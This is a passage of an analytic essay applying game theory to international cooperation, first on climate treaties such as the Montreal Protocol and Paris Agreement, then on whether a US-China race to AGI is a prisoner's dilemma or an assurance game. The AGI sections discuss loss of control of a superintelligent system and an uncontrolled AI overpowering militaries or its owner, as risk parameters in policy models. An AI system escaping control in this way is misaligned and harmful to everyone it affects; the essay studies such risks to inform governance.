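Negotiators have tried to create a threshold by agreement. They first settled on 2°C of warming, in the Copenhagen Accord (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2013), and the Paris Agreement of 2015 added an effort to stay below 1.5°C. But governments suffer no sudden loss when they miss a political target. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now considers it impossible to stay within 1.5°C without a substantial overshoot, and it describes the damage as growing with every further fraction of a degree (Mail & Guardian, *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026). Because the damage grows gradually, governments still face the incentives of the linear model.

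### Making outsiders pay

When free riding carries no natural penalty, other countries can try to impose one. Barrett (1999) classes both ozone depletion and climate change as problems that resemble a prisoner's dilemma until a treaty changes the incentives. Yet the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, became one of the most successful environmental agreements ever made. It began by limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

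The Montreal Protocol banned members from buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later from selling CFCs to them. Members also agreed to restrict imports of goods that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out still benefited from the ozone layer that others were protecting, but it lost export markets and part of its CFC supply. The bans also gave manufacturers less reason to move their factories to countries that had not signed.

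A penalty of this kind grows with the number of countries that impose it. In the earlier example of 100 countries with b = 1 and c = 3.5, an outsider saves a net 2.5 by not cutting. If each member's trade restrictions cost every outsider 0.05, a treaty with ten members costs an outsider only 0.5, so it stays out. At 50 members the restrictions cost it 2.5, and beyond that point it does better to join. Members therefore leave a small treaty, while outsiders all join a large one, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Early members of such a treaty risk making cuts that too few others follow. The Montreal Protocol reduced that risk by taking effect only once 11 countries, together accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

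The treaty had other advantages besides its trade bans. Chemical companies developed substitutes quite cheaply, and by American estimates the United States stood to gain from phasing out CFCs even if it acted alone. In the model's terms, b was larger than c for one of the biggest producers. From 1990 richer members also paid poorer ones to give up CFCs, which lowered c for countries that might otherwise have stayed out. It is hard to say how much the trade bans contributed to the treaty's success. Members seldom had to use them, but that would also be true if the threat had worked perfectly.

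Fossil fuels are much harder to replace. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus modelled a group of countries that all charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from outsiders. The tariff is meant to make staying out expensive, so it does not depend on how much carbon went into the goods. He divided the world into 15 regions and tried carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a tonne, with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent.

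Without a tariff on outsiders, no club held together. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $50, a tariff of about 5 per cent secured most of the gain from full cooperation. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff left many regions outside. Members make the cheapest emissions cuts first, so doubling the carbon price roughly quadruples what they pay, but it does not increase the harm that a given tariff does to outsiders.

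The tariffs in Nordhaus's model also benefit the countries that impose them. A large importer that taxes foreign goods can push down the price foreign sellers receive, so club members have an incentive to carry out their threat. But this depends on outsiders not retaliating, and a large economy may well retaliate. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, also argues that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but warns that trade restrictions strong enough to do this may lack credibility and legitimacy. He would split the problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases, so that each could use whatever enforcement suited it. The closest existing measure to a club tariff is the European Union's charge on the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and a few other goods. It protects European factories from cheaper,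 dirtier competitors, but it covers only those goods, so it puts far less pressure on foreign governments than a tariff on all their exports would.

### The fight at home

All these models treat a country as a single player with one cost and one benefit. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue instead that struggles between groups within countries explain climate policy better than free riding between countries does. A carbon tax hurts coal miners, oil companies and people who drive long distances, and helps wind turbine makers and people whose homes might flood. On this view, a government whose supporters mostly own oil wells will do little even if every other country acts, and one that depends on those who gain from the tax will act even if others don't.

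Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) tested two predictions they drew from collective action theory: governments should match each other's efforts, and they should do nothing unless a treaty limits free riding. They found support for neither in what states had actually done. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied that standard models of collective action don't make either prediction, so the tests could not count against the theory.

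The models above support the logic of Kennard and Schnakenberg's argument. In the linear case, a country's best choice does not depend on what the others do, so it has no reason to reciprocate their cuts. When the first cuts are cheap, every country makes some of them alone. Free riding then means that countries cut too little, so a government that acts without a treaty can still be free riding.

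If free riding is compatible with both action and inaction, and with both matching and ignoring others, as the objection holds, then a record of climate policies cannot confirm it either. Aklin and Mildenberger's *Reply* (2023) is subtitled "The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics". Free riding and domestic conflict can also both be right, because they explain different things. The mismatch between who pays and who benefits explains why total emissions cuts are too small, even in countries with ambitious governments. Domestic conflict can explain why one country's policy swings from one election to the next, which the mismatch cannot, because the country's share of the world's climate damage stays the same.

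In *Catalytic cooperation*, Hale (2018) also disputes that climate change is a tragedy of the commons, in which users overuse a shared resource. Cutting emissions often brings domestic benefits, such as cleaner air, and countries differ in how much they want to cut. Early action can also make later action cheaper, as when solar subsidies in a few countries lowered the price of panels for all. Suppose that in the linear model cutting initially costs each country 3.5, and each country's cut lowers the cost for the rest by 0.1. After 26 countries have cut, the cost is 0.9, which is less than the benefit of 1 that a country gets from its own cut. The remaining 74 then cut out of self-interest, without a treaty or a threat. This still requires 26 countries to cut first, perhaps ones where the domestic groups that gain from cuts already hold power.

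Reciprocity has some influence on voters, but it depends on the type of pledge. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten large emitting countries to test whether one government's pledge raises support for ambitious policy in another. Unconditional pledges raised support, but offers to act only if others acted did not. Neither a purely domestic account nor one based on reciprocity fully explains these results, because voters responded to foreign pledges but not to the kind of conditional offer that works between nuclear rivals.

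### What happened when the United States left

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026). Earlier that month, President Trump had announced that the country would leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which the Paris talks take place. He also pulled out of the UN's climate science panel and the Green Climate Fund, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). OKDIARIO's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027* reports that the exit from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, which would make the United States the first country to leave it. The country has dropped its promise, made under President Biden, to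 cut its emissions by 61 to 66 per cent by 2035.

The models differ in what they predict when one large country stops cutting.

| Structure | What the others should do |
|---|---|
| Linear prisoner's dilemma, no treaty | Nothing different, since their best choice never depended on the leaver |
| Free riding where extra cuts bring falling benefits | Slightly more, since their own cuts are now worth more |
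| The smallest self-enforcing treaty, with the leaver a member | Stop cutting |
| Assurance game that needs every large emitter | Stop cutting |
| Domestic conflict | Nothing different, unless the exit strengthens the losers at home |

So far no other country has followed the United States in withdrawing. The Brussels Times notes that even Argentina stayed, though its president, Javier Milei, is an ideological ally of Trump. By the end of August 2026, 154 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted new pledges, according to National Herald's *Current climate pledges to cut emissions by just 6 pc by 2035* (2026). Gelles and Friedman (2026) report in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* that 197 countries sent representatives to the annual climate summit, COP31, in Türkiye in November, while the United States sent nobody for the second year running. China, the European Union and Canada had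 hosted a preparatory meeting in Brussels in June. There, China's environment minister promised that the absence of some countries would not stop or slow the process, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) gives UNEP's figures for 2025. Emissions rose in 124 countries by a total of 189 million tonnes, and the United States accounted for 133 million tonnes, or 70 per cent, of that increase. All the other top 20 economies either cut their emissions or slowed the growth in them. According to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*, emissions from three of the six largest emitters rose (China, Indonesia and the United States), while those from the other three fell (India, Russia and the European Union).

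This is early evidence against the idea that countries cut only if all the large emitters do. Trump gave notice in January 2025, so the 2025 figures cover only the first year after his decision, and a country's emissions in any one year depend mostly on power stations, cars and laws already in place. Pledges should change sooner than emissions, and they look weak. China promised a cut of at least 7 per cent by 2035, which analysts consider easy to achieve, and Russia and Türkiye submitted pledges less ambitious than their existing policies, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025). No member of the G20 group of large economies had strengthened its target for 2030, as Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025) noted. Together, the pledges submitted by August 2026 would bring emissions in 2035 only 6 per cent below their 2019 level.

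Most of these governments were already doing too little while the United States was a member, and UNEP's director complained in 2025 that countries had fallen short in all three rounds of pledges. This looks more like steady free riding than a sudden retreat, though nobody can observe whether these governments would have promised more if the United States had stayed. The gap between what governments promise and what their policies would deliver narrowed in UNEP's 2026 report, but mainly because UNEP had stopped counting the American pledge.

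*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, a study of earlier pledges, proposes a "US Climate Reciprocity Ratio", the cuts pledged by the rest of the world divided by those pledged by the United States. A high ratio shows that other countries are contributing, but they might have made the same pledges for their own reasons, not because of the American one. The US withdrawal is better evidence of whether their pledges depend on the American one, since it has disappeared and the others have mostly stayed.

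It is less useful for choosing between free riding and domestic conflict, because under either explanation other governments could carry on much as before. It is also of little use for judging demanding treaties. Under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own target, and no member's promise formally depends on anyone else's. Such a treaty can survive a large departure because it requires little that members would not have chosen anyway. In a treaty like the four-member one above, any member's departure would have ended the cuts.

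The American decision could still affect other countries' emissions through funding. Many poorer governments make part of their pledges conditional on money from richer ones, and including all the conditional parts raises the expected fall in emissions by 2035 from 6 per cent to 9. The United States has stopped paying. If the extra cuts don't happen, the reason may be that these governments cannot afford them, in which case the missing cuts would be weak evidence of reciprocity.

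The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, an earlier treaty, is a clearer case of a country leaving after others had stayed out. It set binding emissions limits for richer countries, but the United States never ratified it. Canada did, then withdrew in 2011. Its environment minister argued that the treaty could not work because it covered neither American nor Chinese emissions. That is how a government reasons when it won't cut emissions unless others do. But Canada was also far above its own limit by then, and its oil industry was growing fast.

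## Is the AI race between states a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

The first country to build advanced AI might gain new markets, military power and influence over technical standards at other countries' expense. But a rushed project could also produce a system that nobody can control, which would threaten careful countries as much as careless ones. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends largely on how much racing improves a country's chance of gaining these advantages and how much danger it adds.

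### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), reduces this comparison to four numbers. In its model, two identical countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most human cognitive work. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep a baseline pace or to accelerate by putting less effort into limiting risks.

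One of the two countries builds AGI first and receives A. The other receives B, the gain from adopting a technology its rival developed. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which represents dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.

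Suppose that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. A country that accelerates against a cautious rival raises its chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent. Being first is worth 60 more than being second, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth 12. Accelerating against a rival that is also accelerating is worth 12 too, because it raises the chance from 30 to 50 per cent. The table gives the payoffs for a low and a high value of c.

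| Payoff | Formula | c = 5 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: accelerate, rival cautious | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 77 | 62 |
| R: both cautious | 0.5A + 0.5B | 70 | 70 |
| P: both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 65 | 50 |
| S: cautious, rival accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 53 | 38 |

When c is 5, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but when c is 20, it does better to match its rival, so the game is an assurance game. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than (0.5 − x)(A − B) and an assurance game if c is greater. The model therefore produces both games, although the report's title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma.

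Abraham and colleagues do not calculate how much trust the assurance game requires, but it follows from their payoffs. In the example, R − T is c − 12 and P − S is 12, so the critical trust level is 12/c. With c at 20, a country should hold back if it is at least 60 per cent sure that its rival will. With c at 13, just past the border between the two games, it would have to be 92 per cent sure, so cooperation is possible in theory but still very hard to reach.

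Abraham and colleagues summarise the result as a comparison between the benefits of being first and the risks of accelerating, but their formula favours restraint more than this suggests. In the example, the countries are in an assurance game at the higher cost of 20, even though the prize for being first is 60. This is because accelerating only improves a country's chance of winning the prize. Even if it guaranteed victory over a cautious rival (x = 0), it would be worth only 30.

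The cost c also covers only the danger that accelerating adds, not the total danger from AGI. If a catastrophe would lower each country's payoff by 2,000 and accelerating makes it one percentage point more likely, c is 20. If accelerating adds a quarter of a point, c is 5. The game changes at 0.6 of a point, and nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. People should see a prisoner's dilemma here if they think AGI is safe, or if they think it is so dangerous that going slowly would barely reduce the risk.

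### The Manhattan Trap

Some people want the United States to race for artificial superintelligence (ASI), a more powerful technology that would far surpass humans at nearly everything. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that those who had it would "wield complete dominance over those who don't". Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

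In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that a race would be ruinous under these assumptions.

A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or intervene to stop it. It also requires a way to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is not at anyone's mercy. But a rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a strong reason to attack before the AI system is finished. It might hit data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

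Katzke and Futerman see three ways for a government to avoid this risk, and find fault with each. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. It might keep the project secret, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety work. Protecting the research from spies also creates a problem, because rivals who can't steal it to keep pace have more reason to attack.

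A state that avoided war could still lose control of the AI system it had built. A system able to overpower any army could overpower its owner's, and the sudden leap in capability would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over its rivals, so an American project meant to protect democracy from China could end American democracy.

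Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their term for an assurance game. This requires that a state prefer restraint even when it is certain that its rival is holding back (R > T). Some of the dangers they describe are weaker when the rival holds back. A state with no competitor can spend years on safety, which removes part of the risk of losing control. The risk of attack remains, because a rival that has given up superintelligence still has missiles. The danger to democracy also remains, but whether it lowers T depends on whose payoff counts, because citizens would lose from a coup while the leader who controlled the system might gain.

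### How much trust would be enough

Katzke and Futerman's payoff table for their trust dilemma appears to contain a slip. The first number in each cell is usually the row player's payoff. On that reading, a player whose rival defects gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is then the best choice whatever the rival does, and neither side needs to trust the other. In their text, however, a player should defect if the other does. Swapping the numbers in the two cells where the players choose differently gives the game they describe, with T = 2, R = 10, P = 1 and S = 0. The critical trust level is then 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

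With so low a threshold, even poor monitoring would be enough, and Katzke and Futerman argue that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". But the payoffs in the table are only illustrative, and another example in the same paper requires far more trust. In that example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build the system instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman say that a government concerned with its own survival would build the system.

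Such a government would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build. More generally, if building leads to disaster with probability r whatever the rival does, and a rival's success is equally disastrous, the critical trust level, meaning how sure a government must be of its rival's restraint before it holds back, is 1 − r. Trust of 11 per cent would be enough only for a government that thought its own project had about an 89 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

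Inspectors would have to do much more to meet some of these thresholds than others. Suppose a government initially thinks its rival is equally likely to cheat or comply. It sends in inspectors who never raise false alarms, and they find nothing.

| Source of the payoffs | Trust required | Share of cheats that inspectors must catch |
|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's table, corrected | 11% | None |
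| RAND's model with c = 20 | 60% | One in three |
| Katzke and Futerman's example of a 10% risk | 90% | Eight in nine |

Katzke and Futerman also claim that the trust required falls as mutual restraint becomes more attractive compared with mutual racing. This is true in RAND's model, where the difference between the two is c, but it is not always true. If S in the corrected table fell from 0 to −71, mutual restraint would still be worth 9 more than mutual racing, but the trust required would rise from 11 to 90 per cent. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care most about survival. This implies a very low S, because a state that holds back while its rival builds superintelligence ends up at that rival's mercy. Weak verification is therefore enough only if mutual racing is nearly as bad for a state as being at its rival's mercy.

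They may still be right that monitoring could work well. A superintelligence project would currently need enormous data centres, which are visible to satellites, and it would look different from most civilian AI work. They acknowledge this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

### What the case for racing has to show

A common argument for racing is that if one's own country stops, a worse one will build the system first. This shows that holding back alone is worse than racing together (P > S), which is true in both games. To show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, someone who favours racing must also show that their country should build the system even if it were certain that no rival would. The hope of dominance could be a reason to do so. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic,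 who in 2024 wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Such superiority would be worth having even over a rival that held back. By September 2026 Amodei was calling for slower development, according to *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* in The Indian Express.

The difference matters when one side is very afraid of losing. Suppose a halt leaves both countries at 0. A controlled superintelligence is worth 1 to the country that builds it and −1 to the other, while losing control is worth −19 to both. If both build, each is equally likely to win. Building when the rival halts is better than halting only if the risk of losing control is below 5 per cent. At a risk of 10 per cent, building against a rival that halts is worth −1, so the countries are in an assurance game with a critical trust level of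 about 47 per cent.

Now suppose that losing the race is worth −10 instead of −1, because the winner would be brutal. Building against a restrained rival is still worth −1, so this remains an assurance game, but the trust required rises to about 83 per cent. Fear of a hostile winner is a good reason to insist on strict inspections, but it does not by itself turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma.

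Several recent writers see the race between the United States and China much as Katzke and Futerman do. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman would base this confidence on agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes rather than on goodwill. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, consider mutual restraint on frontier AI the rational choice for each state. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified and independently audited. Such verification would remove the main obstacle to cooperation in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

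Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also call the situation a stag hunt, but for a different reason. They point out that a company can exclude people from its AI model, as OpenAI did when it blocked users in China, and that one person's use of a model leaves plenty for others. Some economists, they say, call situations with such goods stag hunts. But the type of good does not determine the game, as the example of the two men in a boat showed. Even if two countries can use the same model, they cannot both have military superiority over each other.

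Babic and Wong's better argument is that working together would bring gains, such as more trade and fewer dangerous misunderstandings. These gains would raise R. But they do not compare R with what a country could get by racing while the other cooperates, and that comparison determines which of the two games the race is.

An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a race for powerful military technology is, because neither superpower can dominate the other if both obtain transformative AI at about the same time. Neither side can count on winning a close race, so both have a reason to want a deal. But the deal can also be harder to keep, because a little extra effort is more likely to decide a close race than a lopsided one. In RAND's model, this means a lower x. If x fell from 0.3 to 0.1, accelerating would be worth 24 instead of 12, and the game with c at 20 would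 become a prisoner's dilemma.

Other writers start from the prisoner's dilemma. In Root's model (*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2026, also published by RAND), the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Root finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes existential risks that accumulate over time. Because a large enough shared danger can allow cooperation in Root's model too, much of the disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is about how large that danger is.

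The term "prisoner's dilemma" is sometimes used loosely. China-US Focus applies it to the Trump administration's move away from regulation, which it describes as one country putting its own interests first at others' expense. But countries in an assurance game also pursue their own interests. The Indian Express describes a collective action problem in which companies can't slow down because of other companies, and countries can't because of other countries. A country in that position might prefer to slow down if the others did, which would make this an assurance game.

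In a paper included in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps challenges the assumption that acceleration is dangerous by considering how faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. If this benefit outweighed the risks, c in RAND's model would be negative. With c at −5, mutual racing would be worth 75 and mutual restraint 70, so the countries would be in deadlock and have no reason to want an agreement. Abraham and colleagues consider a negative c implausible, but they were thinking of AGI that nobody controls, whereas Kreps's argument concerns relations between states.

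### Slowing down or stopping

Most of these arguments treat restraint as a single choice, but it means different things in RAND's model and in Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*. In RAND's model, one of the countries is certain to build AGI, so restraint means building it carefully. In *The Manhattan Trap*, restraint means not building superintelligence at all.

RAND's numbers can be used to model a halt. Suppose neither country builds AGI if both hold back, and each values the world as it is at 40. If the cost c is 20, a country that builds while its rival has stopped is certain to be first and gets 80. If both race, each gets 50. Both countries therefore prefer racing together to halting together, which makes the game a deadlock, even though at the same cost both would prefer a careful race to a reckless one.

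If c rises to 70, building alone is worth only 30 and mutual racing is worth nothing, so a halt becomes an assurance game with a critical trust level of 75 per cent. A government could therefore reject a moratorium but sincerely agree to slow down. Its refusal would show that it values AGI more than it fears AGI, but not that it would cheat on a safety agreement.

RAND's assumption that only one country can win also makes racing look more attractive. If both finished at about the same time, they might share the benefits. Suppose that happens half the time, whatever pace they choose, and each country then receives 70 before any cost from accelerating. The gain from accelerating falls from 12 to 6. If c is 20, the trust required falls from 60 to 30 per cent, but if c is 5, the countries still face a prisoner's dilemma.

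### When governments disagree about the danger

The countries in RAND's model agree on every number, including c, but real governments may not. Suppose one thinks c is 20, the other thinks it is 5, and each knows the other's estimate. The less worried government will accelerate whatever the other does. The more worried one gets 38 if it holds back and 50 if it races too, so it races. The less worried government has therefore started a race that leaves both worse off, by their own estimates, than mutual restraint would have.

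The race can also start if both governments think c is 20 but each believes the other thinks c is 5. This is the perceptual dilemma that Plous saw in the nuclear arms race.

Evidence about the danger can therefore change the game. If research convinced the less worried government that c was above 12, it would no longer want to race against a cautious rival. Warnings from the other government would probably not be enough, because a state that wanted its rival to slow down would have reason to exaggerate the danger, and the rival would have reason to discount what it said. Both governments would need evidence they could check for themselves, and each would need to know that the other had accepted it. Abraham and colleagues similarly expect the incentives to favour acceleration until countries build ways of coordinating on "a common knowledge of the global risks".

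### How decisive is the prize?

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the assumption that the winner of an AGI race would gain decisive power over everyone else. Katzke and Futerman themselves think AGI might not produce such an advantage. A country might benefit from AGI mainly by using it throughout its economy, which others could do even if they had not built it first. If progress is gradual, rivals can also keep up by developing or copying the technology.

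A smaller prize makes racing less tempting. If the difference between A and B falls from 60 to 20, the gain from accelerating falls from 12 to 4. Even a loss of 5 then produces an assurance game, though each state must be 80 per cent confident that the other will hold back. If the second developer does better than the first, perhaps because it can copy the technology cheaply and avoid early mistakes, accelerating is a bad choice whatever the rival does.

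But if Katzke and Futerman are right, a smaller prize may also make the race less dangerous. A rival has less reason to start a war over a modest advantage, and a system that cannot defeat an army is less of a threat if it escapes control. In the example with c at 20, the cost is a third of the difference between A and B. If it always stays at a third, halving the prize also halves the gain from accelerating (to 6) and the cost (to 10), so the trust required is still 60 per cent.

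Showing governments that the prize is smaller than they think would therefore encourage restraint only if some of the danger did not shrink with the prize, which seems likely. Terrorists who used a stolen model to design a biological weapon, for example, could do great harm even if the model gave its developer no lasting advantage over other states. Such dangers would keep c high while the temptation to race fell.

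Governments will act on the prize they expect, whether or not it exists. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that President Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins", and that the United States and China also both worry about AI's risks to national security. Trump's remark suggests a large A − B but doesn't indicate c, so it is compatible with either game.

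### Whether one racer is enough

RAND's model also assumes that a single racer causes the full danger and a second adds none. A country whose rival is already racing therefore adds no danger by racing too, so in the model racing is always its better choice, even when the danger is enormous.

The assumption makes sense if the main threat is one uncontrolled system, which a single careless developer could release, but less sense if the danger comes from two militaries rushing unreliable systems into use against each other. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility but do not develop it. In the table below, A, B and x are the same as before, but a second racer can add to the harm.

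| Cost if one races | Cost if both race | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 77 | 70 | 65 | 53 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 20 | 77 | 70 | 50 | 53 | Chicken |
| 20 | 20 | 62 | 70 | 50 | 38 | Assurance game |
| 20 | 35 | 62 | 70 | 35 | 38 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

The game here becomes chicken if the initial cost is small and a second racer adds more than 12 to it. Chicken cannot arise if the cost is fixed and positive, and the appendix to the RAND report dismisses it as unrealistic for AGI. In chicken, verified restraint by one side would tempt the other to race, and a government might publicly commit itself to a huge AI programme in the hope of making its rival give up.

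If one racer already causes serious danger and a second makes it much worse, as in the last row, each country should hold back even if its rival races. *The Manhattan Trap*'s payoff table, read as printed, has the same structure. In that case, "if we don't build it, they will" would not be a good reason to race, because joining would add more to a country's own danger than to its chance of winning.

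## What changes when the rivals are unequal, uncertain or able to sabotage each other?

RAND's basic model has two identical countries that know the same things, choose their pace once and cannot interfere with each other. In practice one country is usually ahead, neither knows exactly how far the other has got, the contest lasts for years, and either side could attack the other's data centres. Each of these differences can change which game the countries are playing, sometimes for only one of them.

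### When one country is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

In their model, the capability gap Δ measures how far ahead the leader is, with 0 for a tie. The winner's advantage W runs from 0, if the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, if the loser gets nothing. C measures the harm from losing control of a superintelligence relative to the value of winning safely, so C = 2 means the catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe victory is good. Finally, σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology, and a higher σ makes the outcome depend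 more on luck.

A country that pauses and still wins is completely safe (s = 1). One that races has a safety level of s = 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that strikes both countries. When both choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability π = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a country that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by g = e^((1 − s)/σ). With σ = 0.1, g is about 4.5, so if the two are tied, racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

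Comparing the payoffs gives the lowest C at which each country would rather pause. The values below use σ = 0.1 and W = 1.

| Who pauses, and when | C must be at least | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the laggard pauses | W(1 − π)(1 − 1/g)/(1 − s) − 1 | 1.59 | 0.39 | any C |
| Leader, even if the laggard races | sW(1 − π)(g − 1)/(1 − s) − 1 | 8.86 | 4.31 | 1.35 |
| Laggard, if the leader pauses | Wπ(1 − 1/g)/(1 − s) − 1 | 1.59 | 2.79 | 3.56 |
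| Laggard, even if the leader races | sWπ(g − 1)/(1 − s) − 1 | 8.86 | 13.4 | 16.4 |

A country has more reason to race when it is more likely to lose otherwise, so the leader's thresholds contain its chance of losing, 1 − π, and the laggard's contain its own, π. Each formula subtracts 1 because a winner that loses control also loses the prize.

When the countries are tied, they face a prisoner's dilemma if C is below about 1.6 and an assurance game if C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Above about 8.9, each country pauses whatever the other does. The critical trust level falls from 79 per cent when C is 2 to 31 per cent when C is 4.

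A lead of 0.2 gives the leader an 88 per cent chance of winning if both choose the same policy. Once C passes 1.35, the leader pauses even if the laggard races. The laggard races until C reaches 3.56, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 per cent to 38. Between these values, the leader knows that the laggard will race but still does better by pausing, because racing too would raise the overall chance of catastrophe from about 6 per cent to 15.

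Roussel and colleagues name four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable. In Preemption, both countries race. In Trust, it is stable for both to race or for both to pause. In Subversion, only the laggard races, and in Safe Harmony, both pause.

| Lead | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0 | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| Δ = 0.1 | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | never | above 4.31 |
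| Δ = 0.2 | below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

Preemption is not always a prisoner's dilemma. With a lead of 0.2 and C = 1, the leader would pause if it were sure the laggard would, but the laggard would race even if the leader paused. The leader's promises cannot fix this, because only the laggard's incentives prevent a joint pause. With these numbers, the Trust world disappears once the lead exceeds about 0.13, slightly less than the 0.15 a racer gains by neglecting safety. Beyond that, the laggard can no longer count on catching up by racing, so pausing alone is less risky for the leader.

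Because W is 1, a losing laggard gets nothing. The further behind it is, the higher C must be before it will join the leader in pausing. This threshold rises from 1.59 in a tie towards about 4.2 when the laggard has almost no chance of winning. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of risky technology races, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, lowering W to 0.7 reduces the C that tied rivals need for a stable mutual pause from 1.6 to 0.8. Raising σ to 0.2 has nearly the same effect, because the race then depends more on luck and neglecting safety is less likely to decide it.

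If both countries "pause" in this model, one of them still wins the race to superintelligence, only more safely. The model therefore describes slow, careful development, although the paper presents it as a case for a moratorium. In a real halt neither country would win, and a country that broke the halt would have no competitor. If each country valued a halt at 0.5, which is what a mutual pause is worth in a tie, the halt would be stable only if C were at least 2.3. If they valued it at 0.3, C would have to be at least 3.7.

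The 15 per cent risk is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues support it with surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. These answers do not establish 15 per cent in particular, or separate the danger of racing from the danger that would remain in a careful project. If racing brought a 5 per cent risk, a mutual pause in a tie would need a C of 2.9, while at 30 per cent, 0.6 would be enough.

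Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. These are evidence of growing concern, but the model compares that cost with the value of supremacy, which polls about AI risk do not measure. A government that expected a loss of control to mean human extinction would presumably put C far above 8.9 and pause whatever its rival did. If such a government races anyway, it probably disputes the 15 per cent figure or doubts that pausing would remove the risk.

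### Does a close race favour a truce?

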